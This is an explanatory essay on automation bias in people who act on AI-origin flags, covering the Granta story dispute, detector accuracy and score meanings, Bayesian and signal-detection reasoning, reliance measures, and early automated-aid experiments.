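# Automation bias in human reviewers who act on AI-origin flags

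## What AI-origin flags are and how people come to act on them

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated signal replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Psychologists first studied it mainly in aircraft cockpits, then in medicine and industrial control rooms. Since about 2023 the problem has also reached teachers, editors and content moderators, who increasingly have to decide what to do about a text or image that software has marked as AI-made. An AI-origin flag is any signal to a reviewer, explicit or implied, that AI made all or part of an item.

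In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta had to respond to an AI-origin flag on a story it had published. Granta publishes the winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize on its website, though its editors choose neither the stories nor the jury. Readers pointed out that one of that year's winners, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", scored 100% AI on Pangram, a commercial detector. Other programs gave conflicting results. According to The Independent (2026), relaying a report in The Free Press, Grammarly also scored the story 100% AI, GPTZero classed it as "entirely human", and QuillBot found a 0% likelihood of machine authorship. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked the chatbot Claude, which concluded that a human had almost certainly not written the story unaided, but then identified passages that did not fit that conclusion. In a public statement, Rausing (2026) called AI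 the most efficient tool available for the job "beyond human hunches", though she allowed that its critique might itself be biased. She kept the stories online until the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, reached a view.

*Commonwealth Prize Review Concludes That "AI Was Not Used to Write the Winning Stories"* (Somers, 2026) reports that the Foundation's reviewers used no AI tools. They talked to the regional winners about how they had worked, examined drafts and time-stamped documents, and after a month upheld the judges' decision. If they are right, two detectors gave false alarms at the very top of their scales and two did not, and an editor could not have known from the four results which pair to believe.

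### Three kinds of flag

The Granta flags all came from detectors, software that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to collect many human and AI texts and train a program to tell them apart. Some programs use features a person could inspect, such as perplexity (how unpredictable the wording is to a language model) and burstiness (how much that unpredictability varies through the text). Others are neural networks that learn directly from the raw text, and these are typically a little more accurate but much harder to explain. Either way, the program outputs a number that measures how closely a text resembles the AI examples, and a cut-off turns that number into a verdict. Detectors therefore flag people who happen to write like the AI examples and miss AI text that differs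 from them, which is why they can lose accuracy on unfamiliar genres and newer models.

Asking a general chatbot, as Rausing did, also produces a flag, but the flag is poor, and Hao calls the approach highly unreliable. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that a checker using GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, flagged 46.7% of scholarly abstracts from 2013 to 2015, years before a chatbot could have written them. A larger model may well do better.

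A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its output so that a matching tool can recognise it later. A common technique for text tilts the model's word choices toward a designated subset of its vocabulary. If the subset is half the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know about it will use words from it about 100 times in 200 words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 such words is more than five standard deviations above that average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so a match can be strong evidence of AI origin. But modest paraphrasing or a pass through a second model can erase the pattern, and developers who don't take part never insert one. As Hao points out, a missing watermark cannot show that a human wrote the text.

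A provenance record is information attached to a file about how someone made and edited it. Content Credentials, the best-known scheme, add a cryptographic signature so that later tampering with the record shows. Software that reads the record checks the signature and displays the history, but doesn't analyse the picture or text. Taking a screenshot loses that history, as does uploading the file to a website that strips such data. Cameras and programs outside the scheme never write a record. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the record since signing, but not that the record is complete or true. For written work, version histories and dated drafts provide similar but less formal evidence, and are the kind of material the Commonwealth reviewers relied on.

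Researchers also define "AI-made" text in different ways. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) found five definitions in the research literature and added two of their own. Some classify a whole document as human or AI, others classify each sentence, and one counts only the sentences whose underlying prompts broke the rules in force. To compare the definitions, they recorded every edit and AI request while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts. Detectors often performed well under particular definitions but badly as general-purpose tools. If a student works out every argument and then has a chatbot smooth the sentences, the text counts as AI under one definition and human under another, and better software cannot settle which definition a school meant.

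### What "80% AI" means

When Turnitin, the plagiarism checker that many schools already have, shows "80% AI" beside an essay, the figure is a share of the text. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report* explains that the percentage covers "qualifying text", meaning prose sentences in long-form writing, so if a document is full of tables and bullet points, the figure may be 80% of only part of it. Turnitin requires at least 300 words of prose and replaces every result from 1% to 19% with an asterisk, because its own testing found more false positives in that range. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) also treats the figure as a share. A score of 30% on a ten-page paper means that roughly three pages have the patterns of AI writing, which can include text that a person wrote and AI edited.

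GPTZero's percentage, by contrast, is the model's confidence in its classification of the whole document, so "100% AI" does not mean that every sentence came from AI. The company gives error rates for its verbal labels: under 2% for "highly confident", around 10% for "moderately confident" and 14% or more for "uncertain". In one example from GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results*, a human article that ChatGPT had polished scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. Anyone who read the 4% as a share of the text would conclude that AI had changed very little of it.

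Originality.ai defines its score both ways. Its help page *AI Score* (2026) defines the score as the likelihood that AI generated the content. *Is That Text AI or Not*, by the company's founder, Gillham, defines it as the percentage of the text that involves AI, and later, in a table, as "the confidence".

Readers easily confuse these two quantities because both run from 0 to 100 and often appear as one large number next to highlighted sentences. They also tend to agree at the extremes, since an essay written entirely by AI should score near 100 on either. They differ in the middle, where reviewers most need help. GPTZero acknowledges that an AI probability of 50% could be read as an even chance that the text is AI-written or as a sign that AI wrote half of it. The Howler, a school newspaper, reversed Turnitin's definition when it told readers that a score of 20% means a 20% chance of AI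 writing, not that AI wrote a fifth of the content.

How people interpret a score can affect real decisions. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a Maryland teacher who sent a 17-year-old a screenshot showing a "30.76% probability" of AI use and lowered the grade. GPTZero's co-founder Edward Tian told NPR that a score under 50% from his product means a human more likely wrote the text. If the same number were read as the share of text written by AI, it would mean that AI wrote nearly a third of the essay.

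Even likelihood scores from two products don't share a scale. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, Jabarian and Imas (2025) calculated the cut-off at which each detector best separated human from AI text. For excerpts from novels, it was 0.0032 for Originality.ai and 1.0000 for Pangram. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Imas add that the companies do not disclose their own cut-offs to people who use the software through its programming interface. Neither a share nor a confidence score is the chance that a particular item is AI-made, because that also depends on how much AI text is among the items being reviewed.

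### Errors in both directions

A few terms recur in the research, and a magazine editor with 200 submissions will do to illustrate them. Suppose AI wrote 20 of the stories. The base rate, the share of all items under review that really are AI-made, is then 10%. The editor's detector flags 9 of the 180 human stories, so its false positive rate, the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags, is 5%. (That 5% describes the human stories. It does not describe the flagged ones, though people constantly read it that way.)

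If the editor rejects one of those nine writers because of the flag, that is a commission error, which means acting on an automated signal that is wrong. An omission error is a failure to act because the automated system gave no signal. The editor makes one by skipping the close reading that would have raised doubts and accepting an AI-generated story that the detector missed.

Overreliance means giving a signal more weight than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means giving it less. An editor who rejects stories because a free website with a terrible record flagged them is overrelying. Underreliance can start with one vivid mistake. Carrie Cofer, a Cleveland English teacher, told NPR that she had put a chapter of her own dissertation into GPTZero and it scored about 90% AI. That result is a good reason to want better evidence about GPTZero, but a reviewer who reacted by ignoring every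 detector, including ones that almost never flag human work, would be underrelying.

Automation bias concerns how the reviewer acts, so it can be present even when the outcome is fine. John Grady, who teaches near Cleveland, puts every essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, he checks the revision history for the time spent and the number of edits, and if that looks thin he asks the student about it. The Maryland teacher, who did not answer the student's request to try another detector (and later said the message had gone unseen), seems to have treated the flag as conclusive. That would be automation bias even if the student had used AI. A reviewer can also check everything carefully, still be misled, and so make a commission error without any bias. Grady's routine is still open to omission errors among essays that score under 50%, because the score doesn't prompt him to check those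 further.

### How accurate text detectors are now

Much of the suspicion of detectors dates from 2023. That year, Turnitin acknowledged wrongly flagging 4% of human-written sentences, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. The best tools have improved a great deal since then.

The Chicago paper has the most detailed comparison. Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres, and had four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write matching versions of each. They scored all the human and AI passages with three commercial detectors and with RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. The table gives the detectors' false positive rates, with the longest texts first.

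| Human text (typical length) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts (970 words) | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |
| Résumés (790 words) | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| News (460 words) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Blogs (200 words) | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews (130 words) | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews (80 words) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |
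| Passages under 50 words, by genre | 0–2.5% | 0–3.3% | rejects some | 29–49% |

The detectors also rarely missed AI passages. In the worst combination of genre and model, Pangram missed 2%, Originality.ai 4.5% and GPTZero 7%. For passages under 50 words, GPTZero's miss rate reached 44% on news by Claude Opus 4, but the rates in that category are multiples of one ninth, which suggests it held only about nine passages.

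These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas tuned each cut-off on the same texts they then scored. The tuning has little effect on the commercial tools' false positives. With a cut-off of 0.5 for every detector, Pangram had no false positives, Originality.ai had 0.1% and GPTZero had 0.7%. The tuning can have a large effect on misses, though, and at 0.5 Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages.

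A newer test had similar results for two of the three detectors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the June 2026 versions on 495 human passages of about 500 words and used each product's default verdict. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. It flagged 10% of the fiction passages, compared with 0.3% of the novel excerpts in the Chicago test. The Chicago excerpts came from novels published before 2000 and Epoch's from recent short fiction, and the software version and cut-off also differed, so it's hard to say which difference explains the higher rate.

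Anyone can also find AI detectors with a web search. About a week after the Commonwealth dispute began, the Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) reported a test of five detectors on ten of the Guild's articles, all from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored every article 0%. Originality.ai never went above 1%, and Grammarly never above 9%. ZeroGPT (a different product from GPTZero) ranged from 5% to 76% and gave an obituary of Joan Didion 66%. Sidekicker.ai scored every article between 71% and 100%.

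Ten articles are enough to show that a tool is unreliable if it fails on all of them, but passing all ten is only weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of human writing would still have about a one in eighteen chance of passing. The Guild also tested no AI text, so a program that printed "0%" for any input would have tied for the best score. Pangram's reputation for rarely flagging human writing rests on the larger samples.

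### AI editing and humanizers

All of those figures concern text that is purely human or purely AI. Karr and colleagues looked at what lies between. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had Gemini 3 Flash either polish each abstract or write a new one from the full article. On the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, Pangram and GPTZero made no false positives. (When a test finds zero errors in *n* independent tries, the true rate could still be up to about 3/*n*, so here up to 1%.)

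After AI polishing, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags are right as evidence that AI touched the wording, since it had reworded the text and the prompt asked for more than corrected punctuation. But Karr and colleagues argue that the flags are close to worthless as evidence that somebody else did the thinking, because both polishing and wholesale generation trigger them. Flags on the untouched recent abstracts are also hard to interpret. Pangram flagged 15% of them, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology, and nobody knows how many of those scholars had used AI.

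"Humanizers" are programs that reword AI text so that detectors miss it. The two academic studies appear to conflict on how well they work. In the Chicago test, after a humanizer called StealthGPT had rewritten the AI passages, Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed over 96% of the reworded abstracts. The most likely explanation is that a detector's resistance to one humanizer, in one year, doesn't carry over to the next. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the reworded abstracts still meant the same thing, so evading detection may have changed their meaning.

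People can evade AI detectors without special software. Epoch AI gave models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in that style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, whereas each had missed 1% or less of the text written from a plain prompt. They missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing.

### Writers whose first language is not English

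The best-known criticism of AI detectors is that they penalise people who write in a second language. It comes from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which the detectors of the time classified more than half of a set of human-written essays for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, as AI-generated. The explanation was that learners use more predictable wording, which has lower perplexity, and those detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI.

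Research has not settled whether this still holds for the leading products. NPR describes the research as "limited and contradictory". *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open-source detectors on school essays. It treats low recall as a sign that a detector mistakes human writing for AI. All four had lower recall for English learners. Desklib's recall was 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students, and the gaps for the other three detectors were 2 to 6 points. This disadvantage is much smaller than in 2023, but the paper handles recall loosely, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. The test did not include Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai or Turnitin.

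The explanation may have changed too. In the abstracts that Karr and colleagues studied, higher scores went with long words and academic vocabulary, which beginners tend not to use. That correlation mixes original and AI-rewritten texts, so it can't show how unaided human prose scores. I think editing is a more plausible source of unfairness today. People writing in a second language have more reason to ask AI for help with wording, and good detectors pick up AI-polished wording. None of these studies tested this directly on multilingual writers.

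### Which tool produced the flag

None of these tests covers Turnitin, although school districts pay heavily for it; Broward County, Florida, has a three-year contract worth more than $550,000. Versions also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI tested Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2, but Originality.ai now promotes version 5.0. A reviewer who runs the software can at least look up the product and version. Many flags arrive second-hand, as a screenshot, a reader's complaint or a social media post, with no version and sometimes no product name. An editor who receives only "76% AI" could be looking at Pangram's estimate that AI wrote or edited three quarters of the piece, or at a middling confidence score from GPTZero. ZeroGPT gave the same score to the Authors Guild's 2021 note congratulating Louise Erdrich on a Pulitzer Prize.

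## How much a flag should change a reviewer's mind

Suppose a reviewer does know which detector produced a flag and how often it errs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, then gives the chance that the flagged item is AI-made. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the detector flags AI texts with how often it flags human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the odds that a given essay is AI-written are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, before anyone runs the detector. A detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 1%, which is 90. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio, raising them to 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. This matches the count of flagged essays, of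 which 90 are AI-written and 9 are human. The share of flagged items that are AI-made, here 91%, is called the positive predictive value.

If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector raises 18 correct flags and about 10 false ones. About 35% of its flags are then wrong, even though its false positive rate is still 1%.

Reviewers seldom know the base rate, so it makes sense to try a low guess and a high one. With this detector, the probability that a flag is correct is 65% at a base rate of 2%, 91% at 10% and 97% at 30%. If the reviewer would act differently under the low and high guesses, the flag alone isn't enough to decide the case.

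The false positive rate matters far more than the catch rate. In the class with 20 AI essays, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would increase the share of flags that are correct from 65% to 67%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 95%. But very low false positive rates are hard to measure. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, which is compatible with a true rate of either 0.5% or 0.01%. In the same class, a flag would be right 79% of the time at the first rate and more than 99% of the time at the second.

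The rule also applies when the detector doesn't flag an essay. In the class with 100 AI essays, AI wrote 10 of the 901 unflagged essays, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability that an essay is AI-written from 10% to about 1%. That is reassuring, but it depends on the catch rate. If every AI user in the class used a humanizer as effective as the one Karr and colleagues tested, an unflagged essay would still have nearly a 10% chance of being AI-written.

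### Where to set the bar for acting

A reviewer needs more than a probability to decide what to do. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory separates how well someone can tell the two kinds of item apart from how much evidence they want before answering yes, while a simple accuracy figure mixes the two together. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, introduces it with a person on a foggy street who hears something like footsteps and has to decide whether anyone is coming.

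To apply the theory to essays, we assume that a reader or detector reduces each one to a single number, the strength of the evidence that AI wrote it. We also assume that the numbers for human essays form a bell curve, and those for AI essays form another of the same width, further to the right. The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the reader or detector can only guess. The detector in the example has a d′ of about 3.6.

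The threshold is the point on the scale above which the judge answers "AI". A detector with a d′ of 3 and a threshold midway between the curves catches 93% of AI essays and wrongly flags 7% of human ones. If its maker raises the threshold until the detector flags only 1% of human essays, it catches 75% of AI ones. Its ability to tell the texts apart hasn't changed. A low false positive rate can therefore come from a high threshold rather than a good detector.

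Landy derives the best threshold from the base rate and the costs of each kind of mistake. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is to act when

likelihood ratio ≥ (odds against AI beforehand) × (cost of a false accusation ÷ cost of a missed case)

An equivalent rule that is easier to apply is to act when the odds of guilt, given the evidence, exceed the ratio of the harm of a wrongful punishment to the harm of a missed case. If a school thinks that punishing an innocent student is 20 times as bad as missing a guilty one, it needs odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. A flag that puts the probability of guilt at 91% is not enough, and one that puts it at 65% is far too weak. The figure of 20 is a judgement about fairness and can't be calculated.

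How confident a reviewer needs to be depends on the consequences of the response. Asking a student to show some drafts does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a 65% chance that it is right can easily justify asking, but is far from enough to justify a penalty.

The effect on a detector can be large. On the scale where human essays average zero, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β is the right-hand side of the rule above. Suppose d′ is 3, AI wrote a tenth of the essays and a false accusation is 10 times as bad as a miss. Then β is 9 × 10 = 90 and the threshold is 3.0, twice the midpoint. At that setting the detector misses half of the AI essays and wrongly flags about one human essay in 740. A school with those priorities should accept that many misses. They don't prove that the detector is useless, because the school considers false accusations much worse than misses.

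Airport baggage screening is one of Landy's examples. Bombs are very rare, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before searching a bag, but missing one is disastrous, which is a reason to search on weak evidence. In a class where few students use AI, there is reason to demand strong evidence before penalising a student, both because AI use is rare and because a mistaken penalty harms someone innocent. A magazine that receives mostly machine-made submissions has reason to act on weaker evidence.

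A plain flag loses information because it treats a text just over the threshold the same as one far above it. A graded score can preserve that difference if higher scores are right more often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead people to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better indicates when it is wrong.

### What a reader adds to a good detector

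Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compare several ways for a person to combine their own judgement with an automated aid's. If the two make their errors independently, the best method is a weighted average in which each judge's weight is proportional to its sensitivity. The result is

combined d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

For a reader with a d′ of 1 and a detector with a d′ of 3, the combined d′ is √10, or about 3.16. The table compares this with the results of other strategies. The last column is for the case where half the texts are AI-made and both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

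| Strategy | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 1.00 | 69% |
| Toss a coin whenever reader and detector disagree | 1.77 | 81% |
| Give reader and detector equal weight | 2.83 | 92% |
| Detector alone | 3.00 | 93% |
| Weight each by its sensitivity | 3.16 | 94% |

So even a perfectly weighted contribution from this reader adds only one percentage point, and giving both sides an equal say does slightly worse than ignoring the reader. Deferring to a much better detector is therefore not in itself a bias. Bartlett and McCarley call this strategy "best decides", and it's sensible for a reviewer who has good grounds for thinking the detector is the better judge of the material. Those grounds have to take into account the text's genre, its length and the likelihood that a humanizer was used, since a detector with a d′ of 3 on news articles may have a much lower one on 80-word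 reviews. A reviewer who defers because the screen shows a large red number, without knowing the detector's error rate, has no such grounds.

A reader can also correct few mistakes when the flag is a plain yes or no. In the class with 90 right flags and 9 wrong ones, a flag puts the odds at 10 to 1 that the essay is AI-written. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reader should clear a flagged essay only when their own reading favours a human author by more than 10 to 1. A reader with a d′ of 1 forms an impression that strong for about 4% of human essays, and so would rescue one wrongly flagged student in roughly every three such classes.

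The reader becomes more useful when false accusations do serious harm. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a miss, the teacher should act on a flag only when their own reading of the text also favours AI by at least 2 to 1. Under that rule, the teacher would act on about 38 of the 90 right flags and only 1 of the 9 wrong ones.

All of this assumes independent errors, which is unlikely when the reader and the detector are looking at the same prose. An essay by a student who likes tidy paragraphs and stock transitions may strike both as machine-made. Let ρ stand for the correlation between their errors. The formula becomes

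combined d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

With the same reader and detector, the combined figure falls from 3.16 at a correlation of 0 to 3.03 at 0.2, and to exactly 3 at one third, which is no gain over the detector alone. It rises to 3.06 at 0.5, but that gain is useless in practice because it comes from giving the reader's suspicion a negative weight. When the two judges share so much error, strong suspicion from the reader, the weaker judge, is mostly a sign that the writer's style has misled both, so the ideal calculation subtracts it. No teacher reasons that way, and one who counts suspicion as evidence for AI gains nothing once the correlation reaches one third.

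People and software share errors in other tasks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, to simulate a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie when the first disagrees with an AI, and neither person sees the AI's answer. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. When it was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, and so was slightly more likely to repeat the AI's mistake than to correct it. None of the ten tasks involved recognising AI-written text, where the correlation between human and software errors could be higher or lower.

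A reviewer can do better by looking at evidence the detector hasn't seen. A quirk of style that fools a detector has no obvious effect on whether a student has drafts or can explain the argument in an interview. Suppose a full and plausible edit history is ten times as common among students who wrote their own essays as among those who didn't. Finding one would cut the odds that a flagged essay is AI-written from 10 to 1 to even, and in the class with 20 AI essays, the probability would fall from 65% to about 16%. The factor of ten is invented, and a determined student can fake an edit history by retyping a chatbot's essay by hand, but even imperfect evidence of this kind can tell a reviewer more than rereading the prose.

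In a parallel case from medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions made no difference on average.

Drafts are also easier to check than a score. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps people do better than either they or the AI would alone mainly when it lets them verify the answer. If an AI draws a path out of a maze, anyone can check it by following the line. The highlighted sentences in a detector's report indicate what drove the score, but they give the reader no way to confirm who wrote them.

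### Counting the same evidence twice

Many teachers run a detector only on essays that already look suspicious, which raises the base rate of AI-written essays among those they check. But if the same stylistic cue caused both the suspicion and the flag, the teacher may count that cue twice as evidence.

In the earlier example of a class with 100 AI essays among 1,000, if 60 of the AI essays and 90 of the human ones look suspicious to the teacher, the odds that a suspicious essay is AI-written are 60 to 90, or 2 to 3. The teacher multiplies these odds by the detector's usual likelihood ratio of 90, gets 60 to 1, and concludes that a suspicious essay the detector flags is over 98% likely to be AI-written.

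That calculation is right only if suspicious-looking human essays trigger the detector no more often than other human essays. At the opposite extreme, all nine human essays that the detector would wrongly flag are among the 90 that look suspicious, so the false positive rate in that group is 10% instead of 1%. If the detector still catches 90% of the AI essays there, it flags 54 AI essays and 9 human ones, and 86% of its flags are right. That is lower than the 91% the teacher would have got by running the detector on every essay, because screening by eye removed some of the AI essays but none of the human essays that the detector wrongly flags.

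In theory, the remedy is to use the likelihood ratio for essays that already look suspicious, which here is 9 rather than 90. Vendors don't publish error rates for such essays, and it's hard to see how they could, since teachers differ in what they find suspicious. A rougher remedy, when a teacher has chosen an essay for its style, is to treat a flag as weaker evidence than the advertised error rate implies.

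A second detector may repeat the first one's mistakes. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts and their errors were independent, both would flag the same human text only once in 10,000. Pangram and Grammarly both scored the Granta story 100% AI. If the Commonwealth reviewers were right that a human wrote it, shared weaknesses are a likelier explanation than such a rare coincidence, and two detectors that agree deserve much less than twice the trust given to one.

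Agarwal and colleagues put double counting into a formal model of how people combine evidence:

log odds = *b* × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + *d* × (log odds from the person's own evidence)

An ideal reasoner sets *b* and *d* to 1 and calculates the AI's likelihood ratio given the evidence they have already seen. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, and "automation neglect" as the reverse. Someone who fails to account for this earlier evidence, and treats overlapping evidence as separate, commits "signal dependence neglect", which they found among their radiologists. They prove that automation neglect alone still leaves a person better off with the AI than without it, but that signal dependence neglect can make decisions worse for some combinations of evidence.

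Their definition of automation bias covers only how people weigh evidence they already have. A teacher who would otherwise have asked for drafts might stop looking once a flag appears. That teacher could weigh the available evidence perfectly and still show automation bias in the broader sense.

### Defining appropriate reliance

Researchers who want to measure overreliance and underreliance need a definition of the right amount. The most common one is that people should accept an AI's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* calls this "outcome-graded" reliance and objects that nobody can apply it until the answer is known. It also gives contradictory verdicts on identical choices. If two loan applications have the same details and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice was appropriate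 once and inappropriate once. The paper proposes a "strategy-graded" standard, under which a person should follow the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. By that standard, an editor who follows a flag that is right 99 times in 100 has not overrelied on the hundredth occasion. (Whether 99% was enough to reject the writer is the separate question of costs.)

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, keep the outcome-based approach but make it more precise. Participants decide first, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Two numbers are more informative than one, since someone who always accepts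 the AI's advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance was 30%, which they describe as severe underreliance, and relative self-reliance was 72%. But they had chosen the 16 reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, although it was 86% accurate in general. Reluctance to switch is hard to call a mistake when the advice is no better than a coin toss, and the measure can't account for that.

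Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and AI together outperform each of them alone. Always following the AI can never qualify, because it only matches the AI's performance. Yet they acknowledge that always following the better judge is right when its errors are random. A teacher with a d′ of 1 and a detector with a d′ of 3 might gain almost nothing by combining their judgments, and would fail this test even while doing as well as possible.

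They also exclude every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This is a serious gap for AI-origin flags. When a teacher submits only suspicious essays, every flag agrees with the teacher's first impression, so the measure leaves out the cases where double counting occurs.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, score decisions by expected payoff rather than as right or wrong, so the score can include the greater harm of a false accusation. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal reasoner who sees the item and both recommendations and picks the better recommendation each time. The shortfall divides into reliance loss, which comes from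 following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it about as often as one should but on the wrong items. For example, an editor who should side with the detector in eight of ten disagreements might do so eight times, but include the two where the editor's own judgement was better. The whole shortfall is then discrimination loss.

The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust it less would have missed the main problem.

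Like Schemmer and colleagues' version, this measure needs a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice and is undefined when the person and the AI agree. The ideal reasoner is also hard to estimate for essays and stories, because no two are alike and a calculation can fit chance patterns in a small sample. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little research on whether the measures agree with one another or stay valid across fields.

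Guo and colleagues allow only two choices, the person's original answer or the AI's. This is the most awkward restriction for a teacher or editor, because a reviewer with a flag that is 65% likely to be right should often choose neither and ask to see the drafts.

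## Laboratory studies of alarms and automated aids

A reviewer who receives a flag already has an answer, and checking it by asking the writer for drafts takes time. Since the early 1990s, human-factors psychologists, who study how people work with machines, have tested whether people keep looking for evidence once an automated aid has given them an answer. Their participants, usually students, fly simulated aircraft or run simulated factories with an aid that sometimes fails. These experiments are the main source of predictions about how people will treat AI-origin flags, although none of them involved an AI detector.

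### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the experiment. Eighty students spent a little over an hour using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, an aid displayed a message when an event needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

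The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It missed six and displayed an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted on six others. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure for wrong instructions was calculated by subtraction from the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent about a real event (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
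| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid had missed (omission errors), while unaided students missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed about four of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The abstract of the 1999 paper says that the unaided students outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Over the whole session, the aided students did better. Each correct message gained them about an eighth of a correct response and each failure cost them about half of one, so the aid would have become a net handicap once it failed on more than about a fifth of events. (This assumes that people would have gone on using a worse aid in the same way.)

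The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but on average they put each figure at about 82%. They made these errors even though they believed the aid was fallible, so telling a reviewer that a detector makes mistakes may do little to prevent automation bias.

In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, working in pairs didn't significantly reduce errors either. Forty-eight students worked alone, and the rest worked in pairs that shared responsibility for watching the gauges and map. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events.

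### Steady reliability and missed failures

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants supervised an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. The automation's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the automation's failures, which the researchers called complacency. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied.

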